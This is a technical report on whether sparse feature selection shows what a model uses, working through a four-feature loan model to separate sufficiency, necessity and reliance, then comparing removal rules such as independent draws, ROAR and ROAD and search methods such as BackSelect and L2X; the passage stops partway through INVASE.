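# Sparse feature selection as evidence of what a model uses

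## What it means for a model to use a feature

Sparse feature selection explains a machine-learning model's output by pointing to a small part of its input. For example, a lender's model might take in forty facts about an applicant and refuse the loan. A selection method then looks for a few of those facts that still produce the refusal when the rest are removed. Each fact is a *feature*, one input to the model; in other settings a feature is a pixel in an image or a word in a text. The few features that the method reports are the *selected subset*. If three facts reproduce the refusal, did the model base its decision on those three?

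Selecting three of forty features to explain a refusal does not necessarily mean that the model used those three. The other thirty-seven may include features that also pushed toward refusal and would have produced it without the three. A different three might explain the refusal as well. One of the three might even be a feature that the model never uses, selected because it usually occurs with one that the model does use. This matters because people act on these explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who consults an explanation to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses one to find and correct a model's reliance on a spurious feature. An inaccurate explanation would mislead the clinician about the basis for the diagnosis and lead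 the developer to correct the wrong feature.

Both of them need *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. The terms around it are used loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature and found the same word used for different quantities and different words used for the same quantity. The use of "necessary" is especially inconsistent, as shown below, so it helps to define the terms on a model small enough to check by hand.

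### A loan model with four features

The model takes four yes-or-no features. A is a late payment on the applicant's record, B is a debt in collections, C is a high card balance, and D is the absence of an automatic payment. Writing 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan granted, the model computes

output = (A or B) and C.

D sits in the applicant's file, but the model never reads it.

Among applicants, A holds for 50%, B for 20% and C for 50%. B and C are independent of everything else. D equals A for 90% of applicants, because people who miss payments mostly have no automatic payment set up. So 60% of applicants have A or B or both (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), half of those also have C, and the model refuses 30% of all applications.

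The applicant to explain has all four features, and the model refuses the loan.

### Which features suffice

A *sufficient subset* preserves the output when every other feature is removed under a stated removal rule. The removal rule settles what stands in for a removed feature (a fixed value, say, or a draw from the data), and the next section is about how to choose one. Here the strictest version will do: the output must stay the same whatever values the removed features take. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, write the condition for a subset S and an input x as

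f(x on S; z elsewhere) = f(x), for every possible z.

We hold the features in S at the applicant's values, try every combination of values for the other features, and check whether the output ever changes.

If we hold A and C fixed, the output is (1 or B) and 1, which is 1 whatever B and D are, so {A,C} suffices. {B,C} suffices for the same reason. {A,B} does not, because a low card balance would turn the refusal into a loan. {C} alone does not suffice either, because the applicant might have neither a late payment nor a debt in collections. Six of the sixteen possible subsets suffice, namely {A,C}, {B,C} and the four larger sets that contain at least one of them.

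Those four include unnecessary features. A *minimal subset* is a sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if any one member is removed, and here only {A,C} and {B,C} qualify. A minimal subset is not always the smallest one. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for questions of this kind, gives a four-feature example in which one input has two minimal subsets, one made of features 1 and 2 and the other of features 1, 3 and 4. The larger subset is minimal because removing any of its features would make it insufficient. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "abductive explanation", "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for a minimal subset.

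A method that reports either {A,C} or {B,C} for this applicant has therefore made no error. However, someone who sees only {A,C} will learn about the late payment and the card balance but not the debt in collections.

### Which features are necessary

A feature is *necessary* if removing it, while keeping the rest, changes the output. Removing the late payment gives (0 or 1) and 1, which is still a refusal. Removing the debt in collections also leaves a refusal, and setting up an automatic payment doesn't change the output either. Lowering the card balance (C) gives (1 or 1) and 0, and the loan is approved, so C is the only feature necessary by itself.

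Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature necessary for a decision if it belongs to every minimal sufficient subset, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. C is in both {A,C} and {B,C}, so it is necessary under this definition too, and the two definitions agree in general. If changing a feature by itself can flip the output, no subset without that feature is sufficient, because leaving it out means letting it vary. If changing it by itself never flips the output, all the other features together form a sufficient subset, which contains a minimal one without that feature. Bassan and colleagues prove the same equivalence. It lets us check whether a feature is necessary for a decision without listing the minimal subsets, which may be very numerous.

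Features can also be necessary as a group. Neither A nor B is necessary alone, but the pair {A,B} is, because the model grants the loan if both are cleared. An investigator who removes one feature at a time will see no effect and may conclude that the model uses neither. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) takes such groups as its basic unit, defining a "necessary reason" as a minimal part of the input that is certain to change the decision if altered in the right way. The way it is altered matters when features have more than two values. For example, a large cut in a card balance may overturn a refusal that a small cut would not.

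*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stronger definition, under which a set of features is necessary only if removing it brings the model's output back to its average over some reference population, within a chosen tolerance. C fails that test here. If we replace the applicant's card balance with balances drawn from the whole population, the model still refuses half the time, because the late payment and the debt remain, whereas it refuses only 30% of applicants overall. So "C is necessary" is true under one published definition and false under another, unless the tolerance is at least 0.2.

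### What the model relies on

*Reliance* is a property of the whole model. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the others held fixed, changes the output for some inputs. Testing only the applicant with all four features would miss the model's reliance on the late payment (A), because removing it doesn't change the output when the debt in collections (B) is present. Changing A does change the output for applicants who have C but not B, who make up 40% of the population (0.8 × 0.5). Changing B changes the output for the 25% who have C but not A, and changing C changes it for the 60% who have A or B. Changing D doesn't change the output for any applicant.

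| Feature | In a minimal subset for this applicant? | Necessary by itself for this applicant? | Does the model rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, late payment | Yes, {A,C} | No | Yes |
| B, debt in collections | Yes, {B,C} | No | Yes |
| C, high card balance | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| D, no automatic payment | No | No | No |

Sufficiency, necessity and reliance are thus three different claims, and they pick out different features even for the same model and applicant. The fact that {A,C} is sufficient is no evidence that the model ignores B, and the fact that only C is necessary doesn't show that the model ignores A or B.

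In this example, the features that appear in some minimal subset happen to be exactly the ones the model relies on, but this is not always the case. Huang and colleagues give a classifier that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or 1 and 4, or 3 and 4. When only feature 2 is on, the output is 0. The minimal subsets are {1,3} and {1,4}, because keeping feature 1 and either 3 or 4 off guarantees that output. Feature 2 appears in neither subset, so it is irrelevant to this decision. Yet the classifier does rely on feature 2, which alone decides the output when feature 1 is on and features 3 and 4 are off. An auditor who correctly found every minimal subset for that one input would still wrongly conclude that the model does not use feature 2.

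A bare list of features can be read as a claim that the output depends on these features or as a claim that they are enough to support it, an ambiguity Shanklin and colleagues point out for selected subsets in general. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so we can't check it until we know which claim is being made. For example, {A,C} is perfectly faithful if it means that these two features are enough for the refusal, but it is wrong about A if it means that the refusal depends on each of them.

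The wrong reading can harm the applicant. Subhash and colleagues remark that a list of features for a loan applicant to change should contain no false positives, meaning that acting on a listed feature should change the output. Someone who gets {A,C} and spends a year clearing the late payment will be refused again. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, tests for this kind of failure, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer told that the refusal came from A and C would probably predict that the same applicant without A would get the loan, but the model would still refuse.

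### One decision and the whole model

An explanation is *local* if it covers a single output and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Sufficiency and necessity, as used so far, are local and vary between applicants. Someone with A and C but not B has only one minimal subset, {A,C}, so the late payment is necessary. Someone without C gets the loan, and {C} alone suffices to explain why, regardless of the late payment and the debt.

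Sufficiency can also be defined globally. Bassan and colleagues call a subset of features globally sufficient if it suffices for every input, and they prove that any nontrivial model with yes-or-no features has exactly one minimal globally sufficient subset, which is {A,B,C} for the loan model. A single decision can have several minimal sufficient subsets, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Bassan and colleagues also prove that every feature is either necessary for at least one input or redundant for all of them, which links the global idea of reliance to the local idea of necessity: a model relies on a feature if that feature is necessary for at least one input.

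Proving that a model relies on a feature takes less evidence than proving that it doesn't. If changing A flips the decision for one applicant, the model relies on A. Proving that the model does *not* rely on D requires an argument that covers every possible applicant. With four features and a visible formula, reading the formula is enough. Bassan and colleagues show that, for a neural network, deciding whether a feature is redundant for every input is coNP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to do it efficiently in the worst case.

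Working out which features a model relies on in general from explanations of single decisions is not trivial. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness for a given input and leaves the general question to future work. In the loan model, a method that explains each refusal by one minimal subset has to pick {A,C} or {B,C} for applicants with A, B and C, and both are correct. The debt in collections appears in one explanation out of six if the method always prefers A, and in one out of three if it always prefers B. The model and the applicants are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the tie-break.

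### What the model reads and what predicts the outcome

People who ask what matters in a prediction often want to learn about the world rather than the model, such as which facts are associated with default, disease or death. For them, the model is a means to an end, and it matters little which of several correlated columns it uses.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a feature can get credit for a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. They computed Shapley values, which use game theory to divide a model's output among features, in two ways. The "interventional" method breaks the statistical dependence between the known features and the missing ones, while the "observational" method preserves it, so that the known features carry information about the missing ones. Using US health survey data for 25,535 people, they trained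 a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit under the interventional method but did under the observational method, because it is correlated with features the model uses.

Which answer is better depends on its use, and Chen and colleagues also tested two uses. For a model of loan default, they let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order given by each method. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, as expected, because resetting a feature the model doesn't use leaves its prediction unchanged. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, fitted a sparse linear model, and found that the observational ranking identified more of the 40. A sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated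 group and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the cause. They call the interventional answer "true to the model" and the observational answer "true to the data", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still divides the methods this way.

In the loan model, changing D cannot overturn a refusal. D still predicts refusals fairly well because it is correlated with A, so it is what a later section calls a proxy feature. The model's formula doesn't show whether D also predicts who would have repaid. This report is about what the model uses, so an explanation that says the model uses D is wrong, however well D predicts.

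### Why looking sensible is no evidence

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper argues that plausibility should not count as evidence of faithfulness, so "late payment, high card balance" gains no support from being what an experienced loan officer might have said. Many loan officers would also accept "no automatic payment, high card balance", although this model does not use the absence of automatic payment.

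They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model. A person who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and a person who does not understand it can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason, which measures plausibility. Human labels have the same problem. Suppose loan officers mark the features that ought to justify each refusal, and a selection method picks the same features. The match shows only that the method agrees with the officers. If the model refuses people for bad reasons, a faithful report of those reasons would score poorly against the officers' labels, even though it is the report an auditor most needs.

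Even when an explanation helps people use a model, that is little evidence that it shows which features the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words to help people judge whether a model's answer is right. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others, and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with which words the model used. The example is artificial, as they admit, but any correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct answers would have some of the same effect.

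An unfaithful explanation is worse when it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of the reasons. More recent evidence suggests that people are easy to convince. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own wrong answers persuasive. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, which randomises the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, it was not about the model, even if it looked reasonable.

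Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, but there is no settled way to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. The usual proxies for selected subsets, such as the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare, all alter some of the features and measure how the model's score changes, so each needs something to put in place of a missing feature.

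## Choosing what replaces the features left out

Most models cannot run on part of an input. The loan model's formula needs a value for each of its four features, and an image classifier needs a number for every pixel. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a method for finding minimal subsets, notes that some models are built to handle missing values but most are not. To see what a model does with only a few features, a researcher has to put something in place of the others.

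The strict test in the previous section avoided this by trying every combination of values for the removed features. That is practical when there are only four features in total. If we keep four out of forty yes-or-no features, the other thirty-six have about 69 billion combinations, and a single strange one could make the subset fail. Practical methods use a removal rule instead, and the choice of rule can determine which features appear in the explanation.

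### Four removal rules

Let v(S) be the output that remains when only the features in S keep the applicant's own values. The simplest rule puts a fixed reference value r in place of every removed feature:

v(S) = f(x on S; r elsewhere).

The reference value that replaces a left-out feature might be zero, the feature's average in the data or, for an image, the value from a blurred copy. Testing each subset of features takes one run of the model, and repeating the test gives the same result.

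With *independent draws*, we copy the removed features from an applicant picked at random, run the model, and average the output over many such applicants:

v(S) = E[f(x on S; Z elsewhere)], where Z is any random applicant and E means the average.

Z doesn't have to resemble the applicant we are explaining. With *conditional draws* it does, because we pick only among people who share that applicant's values on S:

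v(S) = E[f(Z)], where Z is a random applicant who matches x on S.

These two rules are the "interventional" and "observational" methods from the previous section. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide an output among features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two agree in general only when the features are independent.

*Retraining* sets the original model aside. We train a new model g that takes only the features in S, and use its output:

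v(S) = g(x on S).

### Keeping only C and D

The model refuses the applicant with all four features. If a method proposes {C,D}, the high card balance and the absence of an automatic payment, as the explanation, it leaves out the late payment (A) and the debt in collections (B).

If we replace A and B with zeros, the output is (0 or 0) and 1, which is 0. With independent draws, the average output is 0.6, because 60% of random applicants have A or B or both. With conditional draws, we pick only among applicants who have C and D. Of these, 90% have a late payment, and a fifth of the remaining 10% have a debt in collections, so the average output is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. A new model trained to predict the original's refusals from C and D would also learn to output 0.92, because the original refuses 92% of such applicants.

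| Features kept | Zeros | Independent draws | Conditional draws | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {C,D} | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| {A,C} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Selection methods usually accept a subset if the output stays above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, {C,D} is sufficient under conditional draws, and D is essential because {C} alone reaches only 0.6. But the model never reads D, and the increase from 0.6 to 0.92 comes entirely from the information D carries about A.

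Filling in A with zero or an independent draw rules out this mistake. The replacement doesn't depend on D, so adding D to a subset never changes the result. Carter and colleagues use a fixed value, and they note that a feature the model ignores therefore never appears in their subsets.

Fixed values have a different weakness, which is that the answer depends on the reference. If we fill in ones instead of zeros, {C} alone gives (1 or 1) and 1, so the high card balance would seem to explain the refusal by itself. With zeros, we also can't explain an approval, because an applicant with four zeros gets the loan, so the empty subset is already sufficient. The method of Carter and colleagues has the same problem, and returns no subset when the reference input already produces the decision.

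They replace each left-out feature with its average. They found that this changed predictions about as much as drawing values at random, even for neural networks, and they preferred averages because random draws are slower and give slightly different answers each time. Zeros affected the predictions more than averages did, which they took as a sign that a zero was itself informative to the model. For yes-or-no features, however, the average may be a value that no one has. Half of the loan applicants have a late payment, so the average for that feature is 0.5, although each applicant's value is either 0 or 1.

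### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over {C,D} is a small example of a dispute about Shapley values that Chen and colleagues tried to settle. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature should get no credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Independent draws satisfy this axiom, but conditional draws do not, as D shows. Frye and colleagues objected that independent draws test the model on impossible data points, such as an applicant who combines facts from two people that could never be true of one person.

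Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene examples favoured different rules, think being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Even in the gene example, they could avoid conditional draws by replacing the sparse model with an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features. Independent draws then gave credit to the correlated genes as well.

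Another argument for conditional draws is that they can expose bias. Suppose a lender removes a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, but the model can partly reconstruct it from other features. Conditional draws can give credit to the missing feature. But Chen and colleagues add that a plain correlation analysis can find such stand-ins too. It also avoids implying that the model uses a feature it doesn't receive.

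Conditional draws are also hard to carry out. With four yes-or-no features we can count the applicants who match on C and D, but with forty features there may be nobody else who matches on the ten we keep. Researchers therefore have to build a second model of how the features depend on each other, and any error in it ends up in the explanation of the original model. Chen and colleagues assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and others have used more flexible statistical models or neural networks.

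Independent draws are therefore the better choice for finding out what a model uses. But they can still produce impossible data points, and this is a more serious problem for a trained model than for a formula.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The loan formula gives a sensible answer for any combination of features, but a trained model has learned only from the combinations in its data. Its output for other combinations depends on the kind of model and on chance details of its training.

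Shuffling is one of the oldest ways to measure a feature's importance. We shuffle one column of the data, so that each row gets another row's value, and measure how much the model's error rises. This amounts to drawing that feature's value independently of the other features. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that in a model that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

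To measure the effect, they simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had the same weight, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. With 2,000 observations, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly. A linear model follows the same straight line beyond the data, so unfamiliar inputs did not distort its rankings here.

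A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on feature 1, which had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 2. A random forest trained on 200 points made predictions that followed feature 1 where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, its predictions depended on both. Shuffling moves many points into those corners, so feature 2 looks important.

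That result is wrong about the outcome, which does not depend on feature 2. But the forest does respond to feature 2 in the corners, so it relies on that feature in the sense defined earlier. Inputs in those corners may never occur, so an auditor who reports reliance based on shuffled data should check whether it also appears among realistic inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also traces the flaw in unrestricted shuffling to extrapolation and proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate it. One is a conditional version of the measure, which again raises the question of correlated features, discussed in a later section.

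Masking causes a similar problem in text. Researchers often replace a removed word with a special mask symbol that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the usual objection to this is insufficient. The objection is that we can't tell whether the score fell because information was lost or because the input was unusual. They respond that, for one trained model, we know that replacing the features changed the prediction, and that a model trained on such masked inputs would be a different model.

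Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose we train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its output by masking the word. Every explanation compares the word's score with the score for the mask symbol. The training data contained no mask symbols, so the mask symbol's score depends largely on things like the model's random starting weights. Two models that learned the same things from the data could therefore get different explanations. The same problem affects any test that uses masking, including the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores described in a later section.

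### Models trained to accept masks

Hase and colleagues propose making masked inputs familiar to the model by training on them. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to missing words. They also compared five ways of removing words, including deleting them and replacing them with a mask symbol. Some produced stranger inputs than others, but training on masked copies helped much more than choosing a better replacement.

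The method suits a developer who can train the model this way and then deploy it. An auditor who receives a finished model would have to retrain it to use the method, and would then be explaining a different model.

It also changes how a model uses correlated features. Suppose the lender trains a new model on the formula's decisions and hides random features during training. When A is hidden, D is the best predictor of it, so the new model learns to use D. Given only C and D, it should output about 0.92, the same as with conditional draws. When the file is complete, the new model doesn't need D because A is available. The explanation {C,D} would then correctly describe how the new model handles incomplete files, but not how it handles the complete files that real applicants submit.

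*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) evaluates explanations with a separate model, called a surrogate, which learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Because of its training objective, a surrogate with the best possible performance outputs the probability of the label given the features kept. One surrogate can evaluate every explanation method, which saves a lot of computing. But Hase and colleagues object that separate evaluation models may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model being explained.

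### Removing and retraining

The best-known form of retraining is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is Sara Hooker; the study of shuffling is by Giles Hooker.) ROAR compares methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. It works as follows:

1. Train an image classifier and use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
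2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 50% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

The researchers trained five classifiers for each setting to average out chance differences. The random ranking gave the clearest evidence for retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original classifier was right 76.68% of the time on clean images, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained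 on images like these.

Three common methods that had seemed to work well without retraining were no better than random rankings with retraining, and often worse. Two others, which combine many noisy estimates for each image, did far better. These experiments used a 2015-era type of network, but the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% still illustrates how misleading an unfamiliar input can be.

However, the classifier retrained in ROAR is not the one that produced the rankings. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were not useful to the model or other pixels carried the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes reference images for explanations, accordingly treats ROAR as a sign of how well a method finds the key features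 of the dataset. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for tests of a fixed model because it changes the model.

The two questions can have very different answers, as the loan model shows. If we fill in the late payment (A) with independent draws and run the original model, 20% of its decisions change. If we delete A and train a new model on the original's decisions, the new model can reproduce 96% of them by using D instead. If we delete D as well, the best possible accuracy falls to 80%. Retraining would make A look almost dispensable, although the original model uses A and never uses D.

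### ROAD and the shape of the gap

Another weakness of retraining is that the new model can learn from where the missing pixels are. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a good method removes the object, the position of the gap reveals the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained a classifier on only the pattern of removed and kept pixels. For one method, it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. A later section covers this kind of leak in selected subsets.

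Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little random noise. This makes the filled area harder to recognise as a gap and keeps the image closer to those the original classifier was trained on. In their experiments, ROAD ranked methods nearly the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, compared with 0.15 when the gaps were filled with a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original classifier, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

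The filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this limits ROAD to images. In a loan file, the column next to "late payment" may be unrelated to it.

Even on images, a good score on either test doesn't always reflect information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps from various methods without looking at the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. Yet in a 2026 version of the study, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. Another kind improved them in 76 and 78.

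The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid patches, which destroys more of what is in a picture than removing scattered pixels does. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Both removals were random, so they didn't depend on the model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how patchy the maps are alongside the scores.

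### Choosing a rule for a finished model

An auditor who wants to know what a finished model uses needs a replacement rule that runs that model, which rules out retraining and surrogates. Independent draws are a reasonable default for tabular data like the loan files, provided that the auditor checks the inputs they create. When we keep C and D, half of the draws combine no automatic payment with a clean payment record. Only 10% of applicants without an automatic payment have a clean record, but the model's answers for them matter because such applicants exist.

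Conditional draws are also worth computing where the data allow. For {C,D}, the gap between 0.6 and 0.92 shows that the kept features predict the missing ones, so the auditor needs to find out which of them the model uses. Reporting only the 0.92 hides this, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey want studies to state the rule and reference they used.

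## Finding a small subset that preserves the output

Once we have a removal rule, we can check whether a given subset preserves the output. Four features have only 16 subsets, but forty have about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to check one by one. Search procedures differ in how they avoid checking every subset and in what they guarantee about the subset they return.

### Removing features one at a time

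Carter and colleagues start from the complete input and remove the feature that matters least, then the next, until nothing is left. They then put features back in the reverse order until the output recovers. The user first sets a threshold τ, the output at which the decision counts as preserved. The removal half, BackSelect, works as follows:

1. Start with every feature present.
2. Try replacing each remaining feature in turn, and run the model each time.
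3. Remove the feature whose replacement leaves the highest output, and place it on top of a stack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature is on the stack.

FindSIS, named after "sufficient input subset", then builds the explanation:

1. Start with every feature replaced.
2. Take the top feature off the stack and restore its original value.
3. If the output has reached τ, report the restored features. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

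The table below runs BackSelect on the loan applicant, with zeros as replacements, a threshold of 0.9 and ties broken alphabetically.

| Features present | Output without A | Output without B | Output without C | Output without D | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| B, C, D | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| B, C | – | 0 | 0 | – | B |
| C | – | – | 0 | – | C |

FindSIS restores C, which gives an output of 0, then B, which gives 1, and reports {B,C}. This result depends on a tie in the first row, where removing A, B or D would not lower the output, and BackSelect removes A because it comes first alphabetically. If ties were broken in reverse order, BackSelect would remove D and then B, and FindSIS would report {A,C}. The applicant is therefore told about the debt in collections rather than the late payment only because of how the lender labelled its columns.

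The table took 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 runs of the model. With p features it takes p(p + 1)/2 runs, or 820 for forty features. FindSIS needs no further runs, because BackSelect has already scored every subset that FindSIS checks.

The subset that FindSIS reports is minimal, meaning that removing any one feature takes the output below τ. Suppose the subset has m features. When BackSelect had exactly those m features left, it tried removing each one and chose the removal that left the highest output. FindSIS tested the remaining m − 1 features before it reported all m, and their output was below τ. Every other removal left an output no higher than that, so those outputs were also below τ.

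The proof covers only the removal of a single feature. Removing two can restore an output that removing one changed. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when feature 1 is on and features 2 and 3 are equal, and the input has all three on. Replacing any one of them with zero gives 0, but replacing both 2 and 3 gives 1. If BackSelect breaks the initial three-way tie by removing feature 1, the output stays at 0 through the remaining removals, and FindSIS reports all three features, although feature 1 alone would have been enough.

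The same effect occurs in trained networks, which is why BackSelect continues after the output falls below the threshold. Carter and colleagues show a handwritten 9 for which the network's confidence fell below the 0.7 threshold as they removed pixels, then rose above it again. If they had stopped at the first fall, the subset would have been larger than necessary.

Forward search starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the output most. It works less well when features act together. When all the loan model's features start at zero, no single feature raises the output, so the search's first choice is arbitrary. If the search picks D first, D stays in the explanation.

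In one test, Carter and colleagues used a recurrent network, a type of language model common before 2018, to predict how highly a reviewer rated a beer's aroma. The median subset contained 3.9% of the words in a review, and the largest 17.3%. They also ranked the words by how much the output fell when each was removed from the full review, then added words in that order until they reached the same threshold, which took a median of 5.1% of the words. The difference is modest, but ranking words separately misses pairs like A and B, where either can substitute for the other.

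To find more evidence for the same decision, Carter and colleagues remove the subset they found and search the remaining features, repeating this until the output from those features is below the threshold. They argue that the values responsible for the decision must be in the resulting collection of subsets. In the loan example, removing {B,C} leaves only A and D, which give an output of 0, so the search ends without reporting the late payment. It can't report {A,C} because that subset shares the card balance with {B,C}, and subsets in a collection can't overlap. A later section covers searches that find overlapping subsets.

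### Training a network to choose

BackSelect starts from scratch for every input, so a lender with forty features and a million refusals to explain would need to run its model 820 million times. The alternative is to train a *selector*, a second model that takes an applicant's file and chooses which features to show.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a selector known as L2X. The user fixes the number of features, k, and L2X looks for the selector that achieves

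max I(X_S; Y), where S contains k features chosen for each input.

X_S stands for the values of the chosen features and Y for the model's output. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input x, the subset with the lowest value of

E[log 1/p(Y | x_S)],

where the average is over the model's own output for x. A subset scores well if someone who saw only those values would have given a high probability to what the model did.

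The refused applicant's score is log(1/p), where p is the probability of refusal given the features shown. The score is 0 for {A,C} and {B,C}, because both make refusal certain. It is log(1/0.92), or about 0.08, for {C,D} and log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, for {C} alone. A perfect selector would therefore choose {A,C} or {B,C}, but {C,D} scores only slightly worse. Like the conditional draws of the previous section, the objective uses probabilities conditional on the features shown, so D improves the score because it predicts A. A selector with small training errors could easily select D, even though the loan model never uses it.

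We can calculate these probabilities in an example with four features, but not for most models. L2X therefore trains another network, q, to predict the model's output from the selected features, with zeros in place of the rest. It trains the selector and q together to maximise the average of log q(Y | x_S). This average can't exceed the same average computed with the true probabilities, so raising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

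A choice between keeping and dropping a feature has no gradient, which neural networks need for training. During training, L2X replaces the choice with a soft one:

1. The selector gives each feature a score.
2. L2X adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on one feature.
3. It does this k times with fresh noise, and keeps the largest weight that each feature received.
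4. It multiplies the features by these weights and passes them to q.

After training, L2X drops the noise and reports the k features with the highest scores. This takes one pass through the selector for each input, whereas Chen, Song and colleagues estimate that comparable methods need thousands of runs of the original model. The computation shifts to training, which requires many inputs and the model's outputs for them but no access to the model's internals.

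A fixed k suits some inputs better than others. An applicant with a low card balance gets the loan because of that fact alone, but with k = 2 the explanation must include a second feature. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, let the number vary by charging a price λ for each feature. For each input, INVASE minimises

KL(p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S)) + λ|S|.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the prediction based on the selected features differs from the prediction based on all the features. The second is the per-feature penalty multiplied by the number of selected features.

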